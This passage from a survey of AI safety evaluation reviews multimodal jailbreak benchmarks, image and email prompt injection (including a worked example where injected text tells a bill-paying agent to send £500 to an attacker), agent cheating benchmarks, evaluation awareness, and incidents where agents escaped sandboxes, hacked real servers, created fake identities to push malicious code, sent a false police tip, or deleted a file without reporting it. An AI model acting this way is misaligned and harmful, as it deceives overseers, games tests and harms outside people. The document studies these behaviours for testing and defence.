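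Newer models haven't obviously solved this. *Reading Scene States* (2026) presents SceneSafetyBench, which pairs pictures of a situation with a question about it. Across eight models, the attack success rate ranged from 45.6% to 72.3% and averaged 59.4%.

The benchmark's 375 picture-question pairs are 75 tasks, each shown in five visual styles. If a model tends to respond the same way to all five versions of a task, the margin of error for an average model is about 11 percentage points, compared with about 5 for 375 separate tasks. The gap between the best and worst models is still too large to be chance. But the differences between the three kinds of scene, which average 55.9% to 64.4%, could easily come from the choice of 25 tasks for each.

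SceneSafetyBench showed each task in five styles, which was a good idea. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) found that scores on some tests of visual ability depend heavily on details such as the style of the markers drawn on a picture. On SceneSafetyBench, the average success rate varied only from 57.0% to 61.7% between styles, so the overall result probably doesn't depend much on presentation.

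Staged pictures may also differ from the ones people send. *Are Vision-Language Models Safe in the Wild?* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2025) paired real internet memes with harmful and harmless instructions to make 50,430 test items. The memes led to more harmful responses and fewer refusals than text alone. Including earlier conversation turns reduced the problem only somewhat.

A benchmark designer has to make sure that the harm comes from the combination of question and picture. The designer could copy the pipeline that *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) describes for producing training examples. A model first reads the question without the picture, to confirm that the wording isn't already harmful. It then checks that the picture clearly shows what is meant to create the danger, and finally that the two together are harmful. *Safe Semantics, Unsafe Interpretations* (2025) uses a similar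 check, in which a language model answers each question without seeing the picture.

The pipeline also writes a harmless question about every picture it keeps, so that a model learns to refuse harmful combinations of question and picture rather than the picture itself. Tests need harmless cases too. MSSBench, which *SafeRI* (2026) describes, has 1,960 pairs of questions and pictures, half with a safe visual context and half with an unsafe one. A model that refuses whenever a picture shows a knife would do badly on the safe half.

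Low scores for harm can also be misleading. Some models in *MSTS* were "safe by accident", meaning that they gave no dangerous answer because they didn't understand the prompt. Such a model might become more dangerous as it gets better at interpreting images, even if its safety training doesn't change. A tester can check for this by asking the model what the picture shows before counting its answer as safe.

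### Instructions hidden in pictures

An image can also contain a prompt injection. The user asks an ordinary question about the image, and something in it makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. Agents that read screens are particularly at risk.

*AVERT* (2026), a paper about a defence, tests four families of these attacks. Some make the model add spam or a malicious link to an otherwise helpful answer, and others make it call a tool, for example to delete the user's emails. For the spam and link attacks, the tester also runs the same defence on the original picture, and counts a success only if the unwanted text appears in the answer to the altered picture. A tool attack succeeds only if the output contains the attacker's exact details.

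Under these rules, results are again fairly easy to score, as they were with image recognisers, because a program can check whether the model produced a particular link or command. The researchers also measure whether the defended model can still answer ordinary questions about pictures. But they test only four fairly small open models, and they chose the attacks used to test their own defence. The scoring rules would be worth reusing in an independent test of the leading models.

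### The same models with and without pictures

Few studies test language, vision and image generation together. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) tests all three under both ordinary and adversarial conditions, though the revised version leaves Doubao out of its results. The table gives the percentage of responses the judge considered safe, except in the third column, which gives the percentage of harmful requests on which the model withstood all 30 text attacks.

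| Model | Text, standard | Text, attacked | Text, withstood all 30 attacks | Pictures and text, standard | Pictures and text, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6 | 54.3 | 6 | 92.1 | 97.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.1 | 41.2 | 2 | 82.5 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.2 | 33.4 | 0 | 83.3 | 78.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.6 | 46.4 | 4 | 68.0 | 68.3 |

According to the report's abstract, all the models degrade substantially under attack, with or without pictures. The table supports this only for text. With pictures, GPT-5.2 scored higher under attack than on the standard tests, and Grok's score hardly changed.

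GPT-5.2's 97.2% score on picture attacks does not show that pictures make it safer, because the text and picture tests used different kinds of attack. The 30 text attacks included programs that rewrite their requests over several turns in response to the model's answers. The picture attacks were 8,138 fixed prompts from three public collections. Ma and colleagues ruled out picture attacks that repeatedly query the model because producing the images took too long and gave unstable results. The 97.2% therefore has the limits of any fixed test, including that it does not measure resistance to attacks that adapt to the model's answers.

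The 6% figure may also partly reflect judges' errors, because false alarms add up over many attacks, as they do with best-of-N. If judges wrongly flagged 5% of safe responses, a model that always responded safely would still be marked as failing on 79% of requests. But GPT-5.2 withstood the three most effective attacks on only 37% of requests. A 5% error rate would explain only a small part of those failures, so most of the weakness is probably real.

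The judge, a classifier called Qwen3Guard, labelled 80.8% of GPT-5.2's responses to the text attacks as refusals but only 54.3% as safe. At least 26.5% must therefore have been labelled both refusals and unsafe. Ma and colleagues explain that a model can refuse and then give harmful details anyway, but that share is surprisingly high, and it would be good for people to check a sample.

The choice of judge matters even more for pictures. All four models scored above 87% on SIUO, a set of 167 harmless-looking combinations of text and image, and the report concludes that models handle this problem comparatively well. SceneSafetyBench suggests nearly the opposite. The models and questions differ, but Qwen3Guard is also a text classifier, and a judge that isn't given the picture can miss what makes an answer unsafe. *MSTS* found that even the best automatic classifiers weren't good enough for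 this kind of test.

An average can also obscure large differences between tests. Qwen3-VL averaged 80.2% on the standard text tests, but it scored only 45% on BBQ, which tests for social bias. Its average on the other four was 89%, close to GPT-5.2's 90%. The report's multilingual score measures how well each model classifies other people's text as safe or unsafe in 18 languages, so a model could score well and still give unsafe answers in Thai.

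The ranking is now out of date, but the design is still useful because it shows how hard it is to compare a model's safety across media, even when one team runs all the tests.

### Judging generated pictures

When someone asks an image generator for a forbidden picture, it can refuse, produce a harmful picture, or produce a harmless one by quietly dropping the offending part of the request. Ma and colleagues tested Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 on 315 explicitly harmful prompts from the T2ISafety benchmark. Both models refused about 21% of them. Disturbing content and violence were the most difficult categories, where unsafe pictures reached more than 76% and 69%, respectively.

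They then used two jailbreak methods to write prompts about nudity, violence and hate. The stronger method, GenBreak, had these results, with 100 prompts per category:

| Category | Model | Refused | Harmful picture | Harmless picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | Nano Banana Pro | 2% | 25% | 73% |
| Nudity | Seedream 4.5 | 58% | 12% | 30% |
| Violence | Nano Banana Pro | 10% | 25% | 65% |
| Violence | Seedream 4.5 | 57% | 19% | 24% |
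| Hate | Nano Banana Pro | 43% | 33% | 24% |
| Hate | Seedream 4.5 | 11% | 84% | 5% |

The report's headline "safe rates" under attack are 54% for Nano Banana Pro and 19.7% for Seedream. These are averages of the last column, which doesn't count refusals as safe. Seedream produced fewer harmful nude images than Nano Banana Pro but gets a much worse nudity score because it refused more often. If refusals count as safe, the averages rise to 72% for Nano Banana Pro and 62% for Seedream, and Seedream ranks lower only because of its results in the hate category.

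The standard test does count refusals as safe. Its results were 52% and 40% according to the detailed section and 60% and 48% according to the summary. Under the same definition, both generators appear safer under attack than without one, though they almost certainly aren't. The two tests used different prompts, categories and judges, so comparing them can't show what the attacks did. To find out, a tester would have to send the same requests with and without the jailbreak and have the same judge assess all the pictures.

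Images would be hard to judge even with consistent definitions. Ma and colleagues noticed that safety filters often missed nudity in a painterly style or in small background figures. The filters also seemed to react more to blood than to violence. An automated judge may well miss the same things, in which case it would score the harmful images that got past the filter as safe.

Some harms can't be judged from the picture alone. To tell whether a portrait violates someone's privacy or copies a protected character, a judge needs to know who or what it shows. For a separate test based on Chinese regulations, Ma and colleagues used a vision-language model to sort the pictures into safe, unsafe and borderline, and had people decide the borderline cases. This saves a lot of labour, but nobody rechecks the pictures the model confidently misjudges.

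A judge that only looks for nudity or gore would miss a personal photograph copied from the training data, so copying needs a separate test. A tester can take captions from the training set, generate many pictures from each, and search for near-duplicates of the originals. This requires access to the training data, which companies rarely give, and a rule for how similar two pictures must be to count as a copy.

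Developers also try to remove concepts from a model, such as nudity or a living artist's style. Testers need to do more than ask for the concept by name, because the model may have lost only the link between the word and the picture. They also need to try indirect descriptions and attacks that search for other ways to produce the concept. Finally, they need to check that the model still generates related pictures well, since a model could pass the nudity test because it can no longer draw people at all. The January report includes no test of copying or concept removal.

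Companies publish some evaluations of their own image generators. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, for example, lists a system card for ChatGPT Images 2.6 that covers safety tests, safeguards and ways to trace where a picture came from. Comparing such results between companies would require at least agreement on how to treat refusals.

### Audio and video

The January report has no tests of audio or video. RedVox, described earlier, does test speech models, but unsafe spoken answers are not the only risk. A generated voice can also do harm by imitating a real person without permission, even when the words are innocent, and a transcript wouldn't show the imitation.

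A video can be harmful even if every frame is harmless on its own, for example if it shows step by step how to assemble a weapon or makes a politician appear to accept a bribe. A judge that samples a few still frames, the easiest way to reuse an image test, could miss both. Judging the whole clip with its sound takes more compute, and testers would first have to show that an automated judge can follow what happens in it.

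## Testing agents that use tools

An agent can do harm without writing anything harmful. It might answer a customer politely and accurately while sending the customer's address to a stranger. A judge that reads only the answer would miss this, so a tester has to check what the agent did.

To test an agent that uses tools, the tester needs more than prompts. The test requires an environment, meaning the files, accounts and tools that the agent can act on, and a task for it to carry out there. It also requires a record of every step and a check on the final state of the environment, for instance that the account shows the right payment and no other.

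A test that checks only the final state can miss what an agent did wrong. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes audits in which some models fabricated replacement records without telling the user. Counting the records would not reveal the fabrication.

The agent also must not be able to tamper with the record or the check. *Every Model Cheats* (2026), a paper on cheating in hacking tests, describes how a group at UC Berkeley built an agent that scored 100% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified without having to fix any bugs. The agent made every check report a pass.

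### Simulated and real tools

Test environments range from wholly invented ones to live websites. When OpenAI reruns real programming sessions to see how a new model would have behaved, a second language model simulates the tools' replies using a snapshot of the code and the original replies.

*Safety at Scale* lists 27 benchmarks for agents. Dividing such a list into simulated tests and tests with real interaction doesn't work well for AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark for prompt injection, because its consequences are simulated but the agent really interacts with its tools. The inbox, calendar and bank account are invented, so nobody loses any money, but the tools are working programs. A transfer adds an entry to the account's list of transactions, and the agent sees the new entry if it looks again.

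One useful way to compare test environments is by whether an agent's action changes something that a program can check afterwards, and whether it can affect anyone outside the test. In AgentDojo, a program can check what an action changed, and the action can't affect anyone outside. On a live website, an action can do both, though the tester may not be able to see what changed on someone else's server. When a language model generates the tools' replies, nobody outside is at risk, but there may be no consistent final state to check.

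### One injected instruction, scored twice

This example is invented but works like those in AgentDojo. A user asks an agent to pay this week's electricity bill, which is in an email in the user's inbox. The bill is for £84 and the account holds £900. An attacker has added text to the email that tells the agent to send £500 to another account.

The tester first saves a copy of the starting state. The agent then searches the inbox and opens the bill, so the attacker's text reaches the model along with the amount due. Next, the agent makes whatever transfers it chooses and replies to the user. Finally, a program compares the account with the saved copy and answers two separate questions:

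| New transfers | User's task | Injected instruction |
|---|---|---|
| £84 to the electricity company | Done | Not followed |
| £84 to the company and £500 to the attacker | Done | Followed |
| £500 to the attacker | Not done | Followed |
| None | Not done | Not followed |

Write $u_i$ for the mark on the user's task in case $i$ (1 if done, 0 if not) and $a_i$ for the mark on the injected instruction (1 if followed, 0 if not). Over $N$ cases, the tester can report three rates:

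$$\text{tasks done}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i u_i,\qquad \text{ASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i a_i,\qquad \text{done safely}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i u_i(1-a_i).$$

An agent that does nothing has an attack success rate of zero, the same as an agent that completes every task and ignores every attack. An incompetent agent can also have a low rate, because if it can't find the bill it was asked to pay, it never reads the attacker's text in that bill. AgentDojo therefore also measures how many tasks the agent completes when there is no attack, so that evaluators can tell whether a defence has made the agent safer or merely less useful.

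The third rate is worth reporting because the other two don't determine it. If an agent completes 80% of tasks and follows 15% of injected instructions, it might complete the task without following the injected instructions in 65% to 80% of cases, depending on how often attacks succeed in the cases where it completes the task.

A final-state check also needs a rule for failed attempts. Suppose the agent tries to send the £500 but mistypes the account number. No money reaches the attacker, but the attack still worked on the model. The tester would see the attempt only in the record of the agent's steps.

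### Three broader benchmarks

AgentDojo covers only prompt injection. *AgentHarm* (2024), *Agent-SafetyBench* (2024) and *OpenAgentSafety* (2025) test other ways in which an agent can do harm:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Size | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | Whether an agent carries out openly malicious requests, using invented tools | 110 tasks, or 440 with variations | Leading models often complied even without a jailbreak |
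| Agent-SafetyBench | Eight kinds of risk in simulated environments | 2,000 cases in 349 environments | None of 16 agents scored above 60% for safety |
| OpenAgentSafety | Eight kinds of risk with real software, such as browsers and file systems, and both harmless and malicious users | More than 350 tasks | Unsafe behaviour in 51.2% to 72.7% of tasks with an opportunity for harm, across five models |

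AgentHarm's 440 cases are variations on 110 tasks, so they provide less evidence than 440 independent cases would. Agent-SafetyBench has far more cases but fewer than six per environment on average, so it is better for estimating an overall failure rate than for finding out what goes wrong in a particular setting.

The results in the last column, such as a safety score of 60% and an unsafe rate of 51%, aren't comparable because the tasks, models and judges all differ. OpenAgentSafety's rates also count only tasks in which something could go wrong, which is sensible because it stops an agent from earning credit for getting stuck early. The models are long out of date, so the results don't help in choosing an agent now. Gray Swan's public tracker has newer results on prompt injection and reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the task's designer didn't intend).

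### Agents that cheat without an attacker

An agent can misbehave even when the request is harmless and nobody is attacking it. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents take shortcuts that the person who set the task would clearly not accept.

In one environment, the agent competes in a tournament to work out where a photograph was taken, based on what is visible in it. The image file contains a clue to the location of another file, which holds the coordinates. Trying to read the coordinates counts as cheating, even if the attempt fails, but noticing the clue does not. The researchers made the tasks hard but avoided obviously impossible ones, because an agent might reasonably conclude that such a task is broken and try to repair it.

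The benchmark has ten categories, and the overall score is their plain average. Nine categories measure how often the agent tries to cheat. The tenth, sycophancy, measures how far its probability estimates shift towards the user's opinions or interests. The table shows the overall score and four of the categories for four of the nine agents, in percent:

| Agent | Overall | Mathematical research | Drawing competition | Menial computation | Knowledge work |
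|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 62 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 92 | 90 | 43 | 100 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47 | 90 | 0 | 100 | 55 |
| Grok 4.7 | 78 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 55 |

Fable and Astra have practically the same overall cheating rate, but they cheat on different kinds of tasks. Without the menial computation category, Astra's rate would be lower, at about 42% to Fable's 46%. Without the drawing competition, Fable's would be lower by 12 points. Their order therefore depends on which categories the designers included. Grok 4.7's rate is higher than Opus 5.5's in all ten categories, so the order of those two doesn't depend on that choice.

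The harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work, can matter more than the model. Excluding sycophancy, Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in an average of 41.6% of cases with its developer's own harness and 96.6% with a general-purpose one. GPT-6 Astra's average hardly changed, but its rate fell from 90% to 50% in mathematical research and rose from 25% to 57.5% in board games. A model's score is therefore incomplete without the name of the harness.

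Where cheating depends on finding the planted clue, the rate is a product of two quantities:

$$P(\text{cheats}) = P(\text{finds the clue})\times P(\text{cheats}\mid\text{finds the clue}).$$

An agent that is too weak to find the answer key will look honest, even if it would have used the key. On a set of matched tasks, Phan and colleagues measured how often models found the key and how often they used it once they had found it. Two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had lower rates of both than three newer ones. The older models' better scores were therefore partly, but not entirely, due to being less able to find the key.

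One can object that reading a file in one's own workspace is resourceful rather than dishonest, and the wording of the prompt does matter. In a chess test that the team adapted from someone else, the original prompt asked the agent to beat the best chess programs. Cheating fell sharply when the team instead asked it to demonstrate its ability against other players. But some cases are hard to excuse as misunderstandings. While designing a protein for an assessment, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's submitted designs, then opened them in its next action.

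Telling agents to do their own work often reduced cheating, though Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more with that reminder. A tester who adds such a reminder may therefore underestimate cheating in ordinary use, where people rarely spell out every rule. The benchmark's designers also warn that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities they planted.

Agents also cheat in tests that were not designed to elicit cheating. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its hacking tests, which have clear rules and an intended route to the solution. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rates for five models ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. AISI describes these as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some attempts.

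These rates are much lower than most of those on CheatBench. AISI's figures estimate how often agents cheat in one kind of work, while CheatBench tests what they do when a shortcut is available, so the gap doesn't mean that CheatBench exaggerates. When AISI asked the models whether they had broken the rules, the models described their behaviour as wrong in fewer than half of cases, so evaluators still need a record of each agent's steps.

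### Agents in teams

Companies often run agents in teams, where an agent might imitate a teammate that cheats. A low cheating rate measured on agents working alone, such as Opus 5.5's 11% on CheatBench, may therefore not hold in a team. Some existing tests involve several agents, such as OpenAI's check of whether its agents carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. But an agent could refuse every such request and still copy cheating it observes. A tester could check for this with fairly little effort by running each task twice, once with the agent alone and once beside a scripted teammate that cheats.

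### What a 96% rate of suspicion means

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that when AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends.

This figure doesn't show that the model was pretending. A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and it can notice a test and still behave as it would have anyway. A cautious model might also raise the possibility during real work, so the figure is hard to interpret without a matching figure from ordinary use.

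What it does show is that the test contains very little evidence about how the model behaves when it suspects nothing. Write $q$ for the share of test runs in which the model considers that it may be in a test, $r_s$ for its failure rate in those runs and $r_n$ for its failure rate in the others. The measured rate is

$$r_{\text{test}} = q\,r_s + (1-q)\,r_n.$$

Suppose a test has 500 independent runs and $q$ is 96%, so the model is suspicious in 480 runs and unsuspecting in only 20. If it never fails, the 95% upper limit on $r_s$ is about 0.6%, but the limit on $r_n$ is about 14%. If the model is suspicious in only a tenth of real tasks, $r_n$ matters most to its users, and the test has hardly measured it.

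Whether this is a serious problem depends on how much the two rates differ. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which OpenAI published in November 2026. The study compared how often six models respected warnings in tests and in similar situations in anonymised records of real programming work. All six respected warnings less often in the tests, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases but only 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. This is the opposite of the usual fear, which is that models behave better when they think someone is watching.

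The likely reason is that the models often misjudged what the test was about. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they worked out that it concerned respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it concerned resisting malicious instructions. A model watching for planted instructions may dismiss a genuine warning as one of them. The test cases only approximately matched real ones, and the comparison covered only six models. Still, the models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing them even though its absolute rates were wrong.

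Suspecting that a situation is simulated can also make an agent more dangerous. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examined an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people during a hacking test. In simulated versions of that test, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

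The researchers recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model thought it was in a simulation. That seems right, since a model could also mistake real people for simulated ones outside a test. Good behaviour by a model that suspects it is being tested is weaker evidence of safety, because the model may behave well only because of that suspicion.

The same uncertainty affects claims of progress. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment). Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping it. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Statements that the scenario might be a test also appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of earlier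 models. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Other figures suggest that suspicion isn't the whole explanation. Anthropic also examines its models' internal workings for signs that they treat a situation as a test and act on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), by the forum user cheema, reports clear signs of this in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 showed these signs about equally often, yet Opus 5.5 went outside the sandbox in 3.3% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. The awareness figures come from a different set of tests, so this is suggestive at best. Cheema complains,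 with some justification, that Anthropic reports how often the awareness occurs but gives little or no estimate of how much it changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

A tester can estimate that effect by giving a model more and less realistic versions of the same scenario. This is more reliable than comparing runs in which the model suspected a test with runs in which it didn't, because the scenarios that look most artificial may differ in other ways. A model may also notice a test without mentioning it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's post, finds that many of the properties that let people monitor agents are weakening.

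More realistic tests should help. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes scenarios that Anthropic based on real internal transcripts. AISI has built a tool that simulates realistic working conditions, and *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) also examines how well four models could tell such tests from real use. But OpenAI warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next. Even when a scenario is copied from real work, an inconsistent reply from a simulated tool can reveal that it is a test. Testers will therefore have to keep improving their environments as models improve.

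### Realistic tests can harm real people

The real world is the most realistic test environment, but an agent there can affect people who never agreed to take part. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several cases. In one, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in a university's server and used it to run commands there and finish its calculations. In another, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police, who flagged it as spam.

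Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. The slow detection is more worrying. Haiku sent the tip on 18 July, but the company didn't find it until 28 September, even though the record of steps existed throughout those ten weeks.

AISI had a more serious incident in July. Its testers had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could find their own tools, as a real attacker would. Shivam reports in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* that AISI ran one hacking test 122 times with seven models, and that agents acted against real targets in 10 of those runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer rejected the code.

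Nine of those ten runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21% of the Mythos 5 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%. AISI had also switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards to measure their full ability, so the figure doesn't estimate how often the public version would do this.

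Trying to keep agents offline can backfire if the barrier fails. In four other incidents, testers told Anthropic's models that they had no internet access, but by mistake they did. In the earliest, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a stranger's computer. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that in only 1% of its reasoning passages the model considered that the machine might belong to an unrelated party. Being told it was offline gave the model good reason to assume that everything it could reach was part of the exercise.

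Several incidents began with a broken test. Opus 4.6 accidentally made its intended target unreachable, then tried eight times to quit but had no way to. One of Anthropic's research models submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. In one of AISI's hacking tests, a faulty setup made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. Checking that a task is solvable and giving the agent a way to stop would make tests safer and easier to interpret.

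Anthropic has now cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders but makes some tests less realistic and perhaps easier for agents to recognise as tests. A reasonable compromise is to run real software and copies of websites on a closed network, much as OpenAgentSafety uses real tools without giving agents access to the internet. The government form case shows that a copy isn't enough if the agent can still reach the original.

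AISI (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one such protection, a program that looks for unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test. The program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

When a run is stopped early, a tester might discard it as incomplete, but the blocked attempt should count as a failure. If AISI had discarded the nine Mythos 5 runs in which the model acted against real people and organisations, the remaining 34 would have shown no such behaviour.

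## The evaluation suites that exist

Several organisations have tried to build a shared safety suite. The four compared here are AILuminate, from the industry group MLCommons; HELM Safety, from Stanford University; TeleAI-Safety, from an institute of China Telecom; and the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026.

### Where the four came from

AILuminate grew out of *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark* (2024), which set out 13 hazard categories but had tests for only seven. MLCommons made the 43,090 prompts from templates, so they provided less evidence than their number suggests. It also withheld the names of the dozen or so models it tested, so the results couldn't help anyone choose between them. Version 1.0, released that December, named the models. It had 12 hazard categories and about 24,000 prompts, half of them public for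 practice and half secret for the official test.

In *HELM Safety*, released in November 2024, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues argued that benchmarks existed for some risks but that nothing ensured anyone ran them on the major models. They ran five existing benchmarks on 24 models: HarmBench, BBQ, SimpleSafetyTests (plain harmful requests), a set of red-teaming prompts from Anthropic, and XSTest, which checks for over-refusal.

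*TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead criticises earlier jailbreak tests as lopsided. HarmBench ran 18 attacks on 33 models but neglected defences, while the later PandaGuard framework had 19 attacks and 12 defences but few ways of judging the answers. TeleAI-Safety combines 19 attacks, 29 defences and 19 judging methods with 342 harmful samples, and the paper reports tests on 14 models.

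Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is the broadest of the four and the only one with a large agent component. It has 17 benchmarks, 12 of them developed with NVIDIA, and reports on 78 models.

| | AILuminate | HELM Safety | TeleAI-Safety | Frontier Hazard Tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First full release | December 2024 | November 2024 | 2025 | December 2026 |
| Threats | 12 kinds of harmful answer | 6 risk categories | Jailbreaks in 12 risk categories | 9 risk areas, including loss of control |
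| Models | Language models | Language models | Language models | Language models and agents |
| Attack strength | Mostly plain requests, with a separate jailbreak test | Mostly fixed prompts | 19 methods, some adaptive | Single-turn and multi-turn attacks, many from public contests |
| Scoring | Five grades, mostly relative to reference models | Average of five benchmarks | Attack success rate, with a choice of judges | A separate rate for each benchmark |
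| Test items | Half public, half hidden | Public | Public | Hidden |
| Updates | Numbered versions | New models join the leaderboard | Users can add attacks and defences | New models as they come out, with a dated changelog |
| Owner and funding | Consortium funded by its members | University research centre | State-owned telecoms company | Company that also sells evaluations |

### Attacks and scores

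The prompts in AILuminate's main test imitate ordinary users who ask for something harmful in a single message. In October 2025, MLCommons added version 0.5 of a jailbreak benchmark and found that models' safety scores fell by about 20 percentage points on average under attack. A good grade on the main test is therefore weak evidence that a model can resist a determined user.

AILuminate grades a system by comparing the share of its responses that break the benchmark's rules with the share for a set of reference models. A system is "very good" if its share is less than half that of the reference models, "good" if it is between half and one and a half times theirs, "fair" if it is up to three times theirs, and "poor" beyond that. If the reference models broke the rules on 2% of prompts, a system that broke them on 0.9% would be "very good" and one that broke them on 2.5% would be "good". These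 grades are easy for a buyer to understand, but changing the reference models can change a system's grade even if the system stays the same.

Only the top grade, "excellent", has an absolute limit: fewer than 0.1% of responses can be violations, or at most 11 on the 12,000 hidden prompts. No system earned this grade at the launch. The limit also requires a very accurate judge, because wrongly flagging one safe response in 1,000 would produce about 12 false violations, enough to deny the grade to a system with no real ones.

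TeleAI-Safety has the most varied attacks, including Morpheus, an agent that revises its approach over several rounds of conversation. But nine of the 14 models it tests are closed, and attacks such as GCG need access to a model's internals. To use such an attack on a closed model, a tester has to develop the attack text on an open model and see whether it also works on the closed one.

Its definition of success is stricter than the one in the worked example at the start. A response counts only if it both breaks the safety policy and addresses the request, so an offensive answer on another subject doesn't count. This should remove some false alarms if the judge can apply both conditions.

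TeleAI-Safety's flexibility weakens it as a standard. It allows 19 × 29 × 19 = 10,469 combinations of one attack, one defence and one judging method. The judging methods range from keyword lists to RADAR, in which several models debate the verdict, so two laboratories could both report a TeleAI-Safety result but have measured different things. The data set is also small, with 342 samples. The margin of error around a 50% success rate is about 5 percentage points overall and about 18 for a single risk category of average size.

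The Stanford team behind HELM Safety runs the same five benchmarks on every model, so the choice of benchmarks doesn't vary between models. But averaging the scores can hide a change in behavior. A model that started refusing harmless requests might lose points on XSTest and gain them back on HarmBench, leaving its average almost unchanged. All five benchmarks were already public, so contamination is a bigger worry than with the hidden half of AILuminate's prompts.

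### The tracker's first results

The tracker's prompt injection test measures how often at least one of 15 attacks succeeds. iAfrica reports rates of 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro reached 64.7%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the worst rate, 94.3%. If attempts were independent, each attack would have a 17% chance of succeeding against Nemotron and a less than 0.2% chance against Argon.

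One tester gave every model the same number of attempts, which allows a comparison that the companies' own reports don't. But the units still differ between benchmarks. The headline figures for chemical and biological misuse give the chance of a break within one attempt, not 15, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4% on chemical weapons is not a better result than Argon's 2.3% on prompt injection. iAfrica adds that the chemical and biological safeguards weakened under sustained pressure.

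*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the reward hacking test, in which agents work through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

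| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The score is the mean across the 25 scenarios, so an agent that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%. The gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could be due to a single scenario, and a different choice of 25 might reverse it. The gap between either company's models and Grok 4.7 is much too large for that. CheatBench also found far more cheating by Grok 4.7 than by Opus 5.5.

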